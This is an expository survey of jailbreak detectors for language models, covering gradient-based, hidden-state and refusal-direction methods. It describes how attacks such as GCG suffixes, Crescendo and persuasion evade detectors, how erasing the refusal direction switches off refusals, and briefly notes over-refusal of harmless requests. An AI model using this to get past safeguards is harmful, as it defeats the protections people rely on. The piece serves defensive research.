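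All ten differences also use the same estimate of f for the original prompt. If the true f is 0.8, the model will answer that prompt in all ten samples about one time in nine, making the estimate 1.0. Each disturbed copy then seems to lower f by about 0.2, and adding more directions doesn't remove the error.

With Vicuna's threshold, Gradient Cuff would block this flat prompt in about seven out of ten runs, while the first step alone would block it less than 1% of the time. Noise alone brings the norm close to the threshold once a constant refusal probability reaches about 9%. On Vicuna, the second step therefore acts partly as a stricter test of the refusal rate, because it catches prompts that the model occasionally refuses even when moving the embeddings has no effect.

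Noise can't explain all of the results. When the refusal loss is flat, noise is greatest if the model refuses half the time, and even then the typical norm is only about 226. That is far below Llama 2's threshold and below the norms of most GCG prompts on Vicuna, so in those cases the refusal rate really does change. Noise could still explain norms not far above 131, which probably include those of many AutoDAN prompts that Gradient Cuff catches on Vicuna.

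A simple control would be to draw all 110 answers from the undisturbed prompt and block the prompt if more than a few percent are refusals. The published ablations, which are tests that remove or vary one part of a method, don't include this control. The result would matter in practice because counting refusals requires no access to the model's embeddings, so customers who can only send text could do it.

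### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Hu and colleagues support the estimate with a theorem. It assumes that the gradient of the true refusal loss φ changes gradually, by at most L times the distance between two points. Under this assumption, the estimated gradient lies within some distance ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Testing more directions lowers both ε and δ, and drawing more answers per point lowers δ. The proof splits the error into three parts:

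$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{d}\,L\mu + r + \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon_f}{\mu}.$$

The first part comes from the curvature of the landscape over the length of the step. The second, r, comes from testing only a few random directions. The third comes from sampling, with $\varepsilon_f$ as the allowed error in f. Increasing the number of directions, P, shrinks only r, so it can't bring the bound to zero by itself.

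With N and P both equal to 10, the bound is too loose to be useful. Even if the curvature and sampling error were zero, a guarantee that holds half the time would require r to be about 86 times the length of the true gradient. For a prompt that the model refuses 20% of the time, the proof gives no guarantee unless $\varepsilon_f$ exceeds 0.126. The third part of the error, the sampling term, is then above 400, about three times Vicuna's threshold.

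A tighter proof wouldn't help much, because ten directions give very little information about a gradient with 4,096 components. Even if the refusal loss were exactly linear and had no sampling noise, the estimated gradient would typically be about 20 times too long and point about 87 degrees away from the true one. Berahas and colleagues give a formula for a number of random directions that is sufficient for a chosen accuracy. By their formula, about 1.2 million directions are enough in this space to keep the error within half the gradient's length with a probability of one half. They also show that the number actually needed grows in proportion to the dimension. Changing one coordinate at a time would take only 4,096 directions, and they conclude that random directions have no advantage for standard optimisation methods.

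A detector needs only the steepness of the slope, not its direction. The factor of 20 is the same for every prompt, so calibrating the threshold corrects for it. On an even slope, ten random directions give a crude but usable estimate of the steepness, with a typical error of about 22%. The support for Gradient Cuff therefore comes from its detection results, and the theorem adds little at these settings.

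### Is the landscape smooth?

The theorem's assumption of a gradually changing slope is also open to doubt. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test by adding noise to the embedding of a prompt's last token. They varied the noise strength from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether the model refused, answered as before or produced gibberish. They expected weak noise to have no effect, moderate noise to trigger refusals and strong noise to produce gibberish. Gibberish appeared mostly at high strengths, but refusals and unaffected answers alternated as the noise grew.

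No single slope describes a landscape like that over any distance, and a prompt may look steep or flat depending on where the displaced copies land. Still, Lin, Niu and colleagues found strong evidence that jailbreaks are fragile. For every successful jailbreak prompt they scanned, some noise strength made the model refuse, while no strength did so for the harmless prompts. Gradient Cuff moves all the tokens together, so its landscape could differ from the one they scanned.

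The estimate has a meaning even if the landscape is jagged. *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies* (2024) describes the standard interpretation, in which the formula estimates the gradient of a smoothed function,

$$F_{\mu}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\,[F(x+\mu u)].$$

The smoothed version of F is its average value over a cloud of points around x, and it has a gradient even where F itself jumps. In Gradient Cuff, F is the refusal loss, and the cloud comes from moving each token's embedding a distance of about 0.02 × 64 = 1.28. Whether that is a small step depends on the length of the embeddings, which Hu and colleagues don't report. If their length is close to 1.28, the disturbed copies are far from the original prompt, and the norm describes how the loss changes over a wide neighbourhood rather than its slope at a point.

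### What the second step adds

The ablations show that the second step improves detection, whatever it measures. Hu and colleagues ran Gradient Cuff with and without this step, and at two target false-positive rates. The refusal rates include prompts that the model itself refused.

| | Llama 2: attacks | Llama 2: harmless | Vicuna: attacks | Vicuna: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
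| Both steps, 1% target | 79.7% | 1.2% | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Both steps, 5% target | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The second step helps most on Vicuna (middle row), where it raises the share of attacks refused by 24 percentage points while refusing almost no additional harmless prompts. The gain is smaller on Llama 2, partly because the first step already refuses most of the attacks.

Another ablation compared two ways of using extra model calls, at a target false-positive rate of 10%. The baseline used five answers per point and one direction, which takes ten calls. Both changes raised the total to 40 calls. Increasing the number of directions to seven raised the average refusal rate on attack prompts by 0.137, while increasing the number of answers per point to 20 raised it by only 0.026.

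Hu and colleagues cite the improvement with more calls as support for their theorem, but better detection doesn't show that the estimated gradient is close to the true one. Seven directions out of 4,096 are still far too few for that. A simpler explanation is that one displacement can easily miss the region where the model refuses, and seven are less likely to all miss it. The result is also consistent with the noise explanation. If the refusal loss were flat around a prompt, more answers per point would shrink the chance differences that push the prompt over the threshold, while more directions would make the average of those differences steadier. Both explanations predict that extra calls are better used for more directions than for more answers per point.

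### The kinship with SmoothLLM

Gradient Cuff and SmoothLLM are both related to randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier harder to fool by running it on many noisy copies of an input and combining the results. SmoothLLM applies the noise to characters, and Gradient Cuff applies it to embeddings.

The RESTA defence adds noise to the embeddings, as Gradient Cuff does, and merges the results into the answer, as SmoothLLM does. The experiments in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) used ten noisy samples and smoothed the first 20 tokens of the answer.

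With 110 model calls each, Gradient Cuff refused 1.16 times as many attack prompts as SmoothLLM on Llama 2 and 1.80 times as many on Vicuna. That comparison somewhat favors Gradient Cuff, because it used a 5% false-positive target while SmoothLLM refused almost no harmless prompts. With a 1% target, Gradient Cuff still refused substantially more attack prompts on Vicuna, 53.6% against 41.3%. On Llama 2 its lead shrank to 79.7% against 76.3%, and SmoothLLM had the lower false-positive rate, at 0.4% against 1.2%.

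## What do gradients on the model's own weights reveal about a prompt?

Gradient Cuff estimates its gradient from sampled refusals, so its score is noisy and can take 110 answers to compute. GradSafe (Xie et al., 2024) computes an exact gradient by backpropagation, the calculation developers use to train a model. It generates no text, and in principle the same prompt always gets the same score.

The two methods also use different gradients. Gradient Cuff measures how the refusal rate changes when the prompt's embeddings move and uses only the gradient's length. GradSafe measures how the model's weights would have to change to make "Sure" a more likely reply and uses only the gradient's direction.

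### How GradSafe scores a prompt

GradSafe pairs the prompt x with the reply "Sure" and computes the usual training loss for that pair,

$$L(x) = -\log p_\theta(\text{Sure} \mid x),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. The gradient of L has one entry for every weight. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another, and GradSafe cuts the gradient of each matrix into its rows and columns. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this gives 1,359,872 rows and 1,138,688 columns, about 2.5 million slices. Those totals match the seven large matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, so GradSafe leaves out the embedding table and the output layer.

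Only some of these slices are useful for detection. GradSafe finds them with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

1. Compute the gradients for two unsafe and two safe reference prompts. The unsafe ones are a request for fake news about China and a role-play jailbreak ending in a request for pornography. The safe ones ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets.
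2. For each slice i, average the two unsafe gradients and store the result as the reference $r_i$.
3. Compute the average similarity of the unsafe gradients to $r_i$, and subtract the average similarity of the safe ones.
4. Keep the slice if this gap is greater than 1.
5. For a new prompt, compute the gradient on the set S of kept slices and average its similarity to the reference:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\cos\big(g_i(x),\, r_i\big).$$

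GradSafe flags the prompt if the score is above 0.25.

Suppose a model has only three slices, each with two weights. In slice 1, the unsafe prompts have gradients (4, 3) and (4, −3), which average to the reference (4, 0). Each has a similarity of 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8 to the reference. The safe prompts have gradients (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), with similarities of −0.8 and −0.6. The table adds made-up values for the other slices and for two new prompts.

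| | Unsafe references | Safe references | Gap | Kept? | New harmful prompt | New harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 | Yes | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Slice 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | No | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Slice 3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The harmful prompt scores (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35, so GradSafe flags it. The harmless one scores −0.15 and passes. The average excludes slice 2 because its gradients point in much the same direction for all prompts.

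A cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a slice can pass the gap threshold of 1 only if the safe prompts' average similarity is negative. GradSafe therefore keeps the slices where replying "Sure" to a request for a cake recipe would push the weights roughly the opposite way from replying "Sure" to the fake-news request. Agreement between the unsafe prompts is a weaker condition, because their gradients are compared with their own average. Two unsafe gradients of equal length at right angles would each have a similarity of 0.71 to that average. About 12% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns pass, or roughly 200,000 slices.

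### Why harmful prompts might share a pattern

Xie and colleagues conjecture that the shared pattern comes from safety training, which made "Sure" an unlikely reply to harmful requests. Making it likely again means undoing part of that training. If the model handles many kinds of harm with the same weights, then a request for fake news and a request for a bomb recipe would push those weights in similar directions. A request for a cake recipe wouldn't, because safety training doesn't discourage the model from answering it.

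Two of their experiments support the conjecture. GradSafe barely worked when they applied it to the version of Llama 2 that Meta released without chat or safety training. When they replaced "Sure" with other replies, "I'm sorry" worked almost as well, but "I", which can begin either a refusal or an answer, worked much worse.

A simpler explanation for these results is that GradSafe might be detecting an approaching refusal rather than harm. The gradient calculation starts from the difference between the target word, "Sure", and the model's predictions. When the model is about to refuse a prompt, it puts most of the probability on the opening of a refusal, so all such prompts start from nearly the same difference. If this explanation is right, GradSafe might miss successful jailbreaks, because they have already made "Sure" a likely reply.

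One result suggests that GradSafe detects more than whether the model will refuse. Its reported precision and recall on XSTest imply that it wrongly flagged 32 of the 250 safe prompts, or about 13%, while Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them in the XSTest study. But that study used Llama 2's original system prompt, and GradSafe uses a much shorter one, which may cause fewer refusals. A better test would compare GradSafe's scores for jailbreaks the model answers with its scores for those it refuses, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

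### Results on ToxicChat and XSTest

Xie and colleagues report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. A random one scores about the share of unsafe prompts in the test set, which is 0.44 for XSTest and 0.07 for ToxicChat. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, so it is low if either is low.

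| | ToxicChat: AUPRC | ToxicChat: F1 | XSTest: AUPRC | XSTest: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.707 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.517 | 0.889 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.604 | 0.246 | 0.779 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4, asked for a verdict | – | 0.604 | – | 0.921 |
| Llama 2, asked for a verdict | – | 0.373 | – | 0.672 |

The most informative comparison is with Llama 2's own answers, because GradSafe uses the same model. When asked whether ToxicChat prompts were safe, Llama 2 flagged so many that only 24% of the flagged prompts were actually unsafe, compared with 75% for GradSafe. The gradients evidently carry information about harm that the model's answers don't. GradSafe still missed a third of the unsafe ToxicChat prompts, and GPT-4 did slightly better on XSTest.

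Both ablations that support the conjecture used XSTest. GradSafe's AUPRC fell from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above chance, when the model had no safety training. With "I'm sorry" as the reply, it was 0.914, and with "I" it was 0.687. On ToxicChat, comparing whole gradients instead of selected slices gave an AUPRC of 0.633, so the selection accounts for much of GradSafe's lead over Llama Guard on that dataset.

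The choice of unsafe reference prompts also affects detection. When Xie and colleagues drew two at random from a pool of ten, AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042, so an unlucky pair could do worse than Llama Guard. Using all ten gave 0.932. Changing the safe prompts had almost no effect.

These results are weak evidence about optimised jailbreaks, because XSTest's prompts are undisguised and ToxicChat's date from before the GCG attack came out.

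### Training a classifier on the gradients

GradSafe gives every kept slice the same weight in the average. Its trained variant, GradSafe-Adapt, feeds the individual similarities into a logistic regression, which learns from labelled prompts how much weight to give each slice. Training on ToxicChat's training half raised AUPRC on the test half from 0.755 to 0.816. F1 rose only from 0.707 to 0.725, because recall rose to 0.872 but precision fell to 0.620. With a fifth of the training prompts, about 1,000, GradSafe-Adapt performed about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of them.

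*SafeQuant* also trains a classifier, but it discards the gradient's direction altogether. Padakandla, Babar and colleagues (NAACL 2025) argue that exact gradient values add needless complexity and that knowing where the large ones are is enough. Their method starts with the same "Sure" gradient and then does the following.

1. Take the gradient matrices from the model's last five layers and stack them into one tall matrix.
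2. For each neuron, mark the 200 connections with the largest gradients, positive or negative, with a 1, and set the rest to 0. The result is a gradient mask.
3. Divide the mask into 16 vertical strips. In each strip, use K-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors, to replace the rows with 20 group averages.
4. Join the averages into one long vector and pass it to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between safe and unsafe examples.

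K-means returns its groups in no fixed order, so two prompts' vectors are comparable only if the program orders the groups consistently. The method's description doesn't explain how the program does this.

Padakandla and colleagues argue that GradSafe's few reference prompts may not generalise to varied attacks, and GradSafe's own ablation gives this some support. They also argue that an attack could get past Gradient Cuff while keeping the refusal probability high. This is unconvincing, because Gradient Cuff's first step blocks any prompt that the model usually refuses.

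The table shows F1 scores from their tests, with Llama 2 in the first two columns and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in the last two. They drew 1,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, to test persuasive attacks. WordGame prompts replace the harmful words in a request with innocent ones. Padakandla and colleagues wrote 600 harmful and 600 safe prompts in that format.

| | ToxicChat | XSTest | WildJailbreak | WordGame |
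|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Gradient Cuff | – | – | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| SafeQuant with random connections | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| SafeQuant | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

SafeQuant's advantage comes partly from training. On WildJailbreak and WordGame, its classifier was trained on 80% of the prompts and scored on the remaining 20%, while the GradSafe figures on ToxicChat and XSTest match those of the untrained version. GradSafe-Adapt would have been a fairer comparison, though its 0.725 on ToxicChat is still well below SafeQuant's 0.85. A random version of SafeQuant keeps the gradient values of 200 randomly chosen connections per neuron. On WildJailbreak it did almost as well as the full method, so nearly all of the gain over GradSafe there must come from something other than choosing the largest gradients, most likely the training. WordGame provides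 better evidence for the mask, which raised F1 there from 0.65 to 0.80.

Padakandla and colleagues also trained SafeQuant on five of six categories of harm in WordGame and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 97%. But the held-out prompts used the same template as the training prompts, so the test doesn't measure accuracy on new disguises.

They then applied GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN to both collections. All three attacks always succeeded on WordGame prompts when Llama 3 had no defence. With GradSafe, GCG succeeded 5.3% of the time and PAIR 83.4%. PAIR's success rate was 18.5% with Gradient Cuff and 5.9% with SafeQuant. The comparison would be more useful if it gave each detector's false-positive rate in these runs.

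MMLU scores give some idea of how often each detector rejects harmless prompts. Llama 3 scored 54.1% both alone and with SafeQuant, 42.6% with GradSafe and 35.0% with Gradient Cuff. In its original tests on Llama 2 and Vicuna, Gradient Cuff lowered the score by only a few points. The larger drop on Llama 3 is consistent with the *SelfGrader* finding that Gradient Cuff rejects too many harmless prompts on that model, including school mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues rate neither GradSafe nor SafeQuant as robust to pseudo-malicious prompts or adaptive attacks.

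### A second anchor word

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) keeps GradSafe's reference prompts and similarity scores but computes the scores for two replies, "Sure" and "Sorry". It uses ten safe and ten unsafe reference prompts, and flags a prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds. When a prompt is flagged, the system starts the answer with "Sorry, I can't" and lets the model continue, which guarantees only the opening words.

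The paper's abstract claims 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe, but the results are mixed. The published "FP" percentages are false alarms divided by all prompts, including unsafe ones, so counts are clearer.

| | ToxicChat: missed, of 366 unsafe | ToxicChat: false alarms, of 4,717 harmless | XSTest: missed, of 200 unsafe | XSTest: false alarms, of 250 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 123 | 79 | 10 | 32 |
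| Two anchors | 100 | 129 | 18 | 15 |

False alarms fell by half on XSTest but rose by 63% on ToxicChat, while missed prompts rose on XSTest and fell on ToxicChat. Changing the threshold could produce the same pattern, so these results are weak evidence that the second anchor separates the prompts better. If the "Sure" threshold and the reference prompts stay the same, requiring a second score to pass can only reduce false alarms. The additional false alarms on ToxicChat must therefore come from a different threshold or from the new reference prompts.

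The paper is also unclear about how Chiniya and colleagues set the thresholds. In one passage the thresholds come from the 20 reference prompts, and in another they come from the precision-recall curves on ToxicChat and XSTest. If the second account is right, they tuned the detector on the test sets, and the results are somewhat optimistic.

Their tests on newer models are more useful, since Xie and colleagues tested only Llama 2. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the two-anchor detector caught 92.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the safe ones. The gradient signal for openly harmful requests is therefore not unique to Llama 2.

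### Conversations

Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several messages. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested GradSafe on such attacks. One of the four researchers, Minghong Fang, also co-authored GradSafe. The team scored the user's messages in windows of one or more consecutive turns and used the highest window score as the conversation's score. They also tried scoring all of the user's messages as a single text.

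The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people and 149 successful ones from Crescendo, an automated attack that begins with innocent questions and escalates gradually. One set of harmless conversations consisted of 183 chats that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about topics such as cooking and travel. The other consisted of 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, matched in length to the human-written attacks. The table gives AUROC.

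| Attacks and model | Harmless conversations | One-turn windows | Three-turn windows | All messages together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | Synthetic | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | WildChat | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | WildChat | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written, Qwen2.5 7B | WildChat | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

GradSafe looks almost perfect when tested against synthetic chats but mediocre against real ones, and its threshold transfers even worse. With three-turn windows, a threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations. Some of those flags are arguably correct, because Sheta and colleagues deliberately left real jailbreak attempts in the WildChat sample, but these can hardly account for a rate that high. The number of windows isn't the main cause either. The synthetic chats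 were shorter, so they had fewer windows and fewer chances of a high score, but scoring all messages together, which gives every conversation one score, still flagged 90.7% of the WildChat conversations.

Calibrating GradSafe on real traffic would avoid the many false alarms, but the scores of attacks and harmless prompts would still overlap. With one-turn windows and a 10% false-positive rate, GradSafe caught 51% of the human-written attacks.

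GradSafe's AUROC of 0.31 on Crescendo means that the successful attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. Crescendo's messages are polite and formal, and the harmful content typically appears in the model's replies, which GradSafe doesn't read in this setup. Llama Guard 3 did even worse under the same restriction, with an AUROC of 0.15 for three-turn windows. These results therefore point more to a weakness of any check that reads only the user's messages than to a weakness of gradients in particular.

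On Llama 3.1, longer windows gave worse results. Sheta and colleagues think that harmless messages dilute the gradient of the harmful one. They tried subtracting a score for the surrounding context, removing directions common in harmless chats and building the reference from multi-turn attacks, but none of these beat the plain method. Dilution doesn't explain the results on Qwen2.5, where scoring all messages together worked best, though all results on that model were close to chance. By contrast, the two-anchor study got good results on Qwen3, but its method and prompts were also different. XSTest's unsafe questions state the harm in one sentence, which these conversations often don't.

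### Gradients on the prompt's tokens

The same kind of loss also has a gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings, which GCG uses to build its suffixes. The creators of Gradient Cuff turned it into a defence. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, replace "Sure" with the sentence y = "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." and define the influence of token i, with embedding $x_i$, as

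$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \big\| \nabla_{x_i} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \big\|_2.$$

Token Highlighter shrinks the embeddings of the 25% of tokens with the most influence, to 0.3 times their original size on Vicuna and 0.5 times on Llama 2. The model then answers the altered prompt. The method has no threshold and doesn't flag prompts, so it weakens attacks rather than detecting them, and it alters harmless prompts too.

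Shrinking the tokens picked out by the gradient cut the average success rate of six attacks on Vicuna from 73.0% to 14.2%, as judged by Llama Guard 2. Gradient Cuff reduced it to 24.3%. Shrinking randomly chosen tokens worked less well, so the gradient helps to find the important ones. On Llama 2, all the defences tested brought the success rate close to zero.

Answer quality falls as the embeddings shrink. Hu and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and quality by adding Token Highlighter to Self-Reminder, the defence that adds a safety instruction. GPT-4 compared the protected model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model. With Self-Reminder alone, attacks succeeded 42.7% of the time and GPT-4 preferred the protected model's answers in 68.4% of cases. Adding Token Highlighter and shrinking embeddings to 0.3 times their size reduced the attack success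 rate to 2.3% and the preference rate to 53.6%. At 0.2 times, the attack success rate barely changed, but the preference rate fell to 32.8%.

Scoring a full sentence may also avoid a weakness of single-word targets. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026), a defence against instructions hidden in images, includes a theorem that when a reply's first word would be common anyway, the input gradient for that word mostly reflects how likely the word is in general and carries almost no information about the harmful words that follow. The theorem concerns input gradients, so it doesn't directly apply to GradSafe, but GradSafe's poor result with "I" is consistent with it.

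In the GCG examples that Hu and colleagues inspected, all the highlighted tokens were in the adversarial suffix. In the TAP examples, they included the role-play set-up and the instruction to begin with "Sure". In both plain harmful prompts and harmless ones, they were words such as "How" and "Please" or punctuation marks. The gradient seems to locate the text that makes the model comply, which in an undisguised request is just the wording used to ask.

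## What can be read from hidden states at one or a few layers?

A detector that reads hidden states doesn't need the many sampled answers that Gradient Cuff uses or the backpropagation that GradSafe uses, because the model already computes these states while it processes the prompt. The detector only has to compare them with a stored direction or pass them to a small classifier. Much of this work draws on a 2024 finding about how chat models refuse.

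### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted the average hidden states:

$$r_i^{l} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_i^{l}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_i^{l}(x).$$

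Here H is the set of harmful instructions, B is the set of harmless ones, and $h_i^l(x)$ is the hidden state at layer l of token i in the chat template, the fixed formatting that follows the user's words. Each combination of layer and template token gives one candidate vector. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction to be the candidate that best switched refusals off and on in a separate set of prompts while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

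Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts have hidden states (4, 3) and (6, 5), which average to (5, 4). Two harmless prompts have hidden states (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average to (2, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives r = (3, 4), and dividing r by its length of 5 gives $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt's score is the projection of its hidden state on this direction, so a hidden state of (6, 3) scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.0. The table adds made-up values for two other prompts.

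| New prompt | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (6, 3) | 6.0 |
| The same request with a jailbreak suffix | (5, −1) | 2.2 |
| Harmless request | (2, 1) | 2.0 |

The harmful and harmless averages score 6.2 and 1.2. A threshold halfway between them, at 3.7, flags the plain harmful request but misses the jailbreak.

To test whether the direction causes refusals, Arditi and colleagues erased it from the hidden states at every layer and token:

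$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

In the example, (6, 3) becomes (2.4, −1.8), which scores zero. The models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions when the direction was erased. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. Google's Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous".

The claim that a single direction controls refusal needs some qualification. When Arditi and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B's weights to remove the direction, attacks succeeded on 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt but on 22.6% with Meta's default one, so the model can evidently still resist some requests without this direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and reports a different direction for each, although the directions for safety refusals are closer to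 one another than to those for refusals such as "I lack the ability to do that". Adding any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses the simple version, fitting one direction per layer on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and scoring prompts by their cosine similarity to it. It compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. The two comparisons give similar results as long as the model refuses nearly everything harmful and nothing else, but they differ for successful jailbreaks, which are harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse.

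### Why a refusal signal can miss a jailbreak

The low score for the jailbreak in the example is based on a real result. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B Chat refused and ran each one unchanged, with an adversarial suffix that gets past the model's refusals, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, hidden states were very similar to the refusal direction for the unchanged instructions and for those with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the similarity fell to about the level seen for harmless instructions.

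They also traced part of the cause to the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. These eight normally drew on the tokens of the harmful instruction, but adding the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to the suffix.

A detector that reads the refusal direction at the end of the prompt would therefore flag plain harmful requests, which the model refuses anyway, and could miss the jailbreaks that succeed. It would add little to the model's own refusals, much like the first step of Gradient Cuff on Vicuna. But other attacks may suppress the signal less completely. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from one suffix and one small model, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. If it does, suppressing it would leave a detector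 with even less information.

### Reading harmfulness instead

Zhao and colleagues give the best evidence that a second signal survives. They found that hidden states group by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and by refusal at the end of the template. Deleting the template tokens after the instruction lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2 7B. The decision to refuse therefore seems to form partly in those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request.

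Zhao and colleagues computed a difference of means at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama 2. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't show whether the directions had different effects. The researchers therefore designed a test in which representing an input as more harmful should make the model answer yes.

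They added a question to each instruction, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, Qwen2 normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction switched many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. The harmfulness direction thus changes how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction mainly changes whether its reply sounds like a refusal.

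The comparison is somewhat uneven because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, since it had almost no effect otherwise. They also had to adapt the question's wording to each model. Still, the two directions' opposite effects on the same answers are much stronger evidence than two clusters on a plot.

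They turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It stores the average hidden state of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts at each of the model's L layers, and scores a new prompt by

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{l}(x), \mu^{l}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{l}(x), \mu^{l}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big],$$

where $h^l(x)$ is the hidden state at the last token of the instruction and each μ is a stored average. A positive score means that the prompt lies closer to the harmful average, and Latent Guard flags it. Fitting the detector requires no jailbreak prompts, since the harmful examples are undisguised requests from AdvBench and similar collections.

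The table gives the share of prompts that Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 (a later version of Meta's classifier) labelled correctly. All the jailbreaks had succeeded against the model in question.

| | Llama 2: Latent Guard | Llama 2: Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3: Latent Guard | Llama 3: Llama Guard 3 | Qwen2: Latent Guard | Qwen2: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 91.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
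| Role-play templates | 100.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 91.4% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 6.8% | 75.0% | 17.8% |
| Harmless prompts the model refused | 100.0% | 84.4% | 78.5% | 50.0% | 91.6% | 50.0% |

The harmfulness signal avoids much of the problem with refusal signals. It identified nearly every prompt even when GCG had suppressed the refusal. Persuasion prompts were harder to detect, as expected, since persuasion can make the model internally represent a request as harmless, but Latent Guard did far better on them than Llama Guard 3.

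The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks because its prompts come from XSTest, and Latent Guard's harmless examples include other prompts from that collection. Accuracy dropped sharply on material from other sources, including ToxicChat. One possible reason is that a single average over harmful prompts represents some kinds of harm better than others. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions.

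Zhao and colleagues also used 50 to 400 examples to train the models to comply with harmful instructions. The models began to accept such instructions, but the harmfulness scores hardly changed. Latent Guard might therefore keep working after a customer trains a model to stop refusing, although the test covered only this narrow kind of training.

### HiddenDetect: a direction made from words

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) builds its direction from a list of words. The method is designed for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Attackers can therefore put the harmful part of a request into a picture, for instance as lettering.

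The list starts with words that the model often uses when it refuses harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues then extend it by translating hidden states into words. A language model's last step, called unembedding, multiplies a hidden state by a matrix to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary. Applying this step to a hidden state from an earlier layer shows roughly which words that state makes most likely. They look at the five highest-scoring tokens at each layer, add any that seem related to refusal, and repeat this until few new ones appear.

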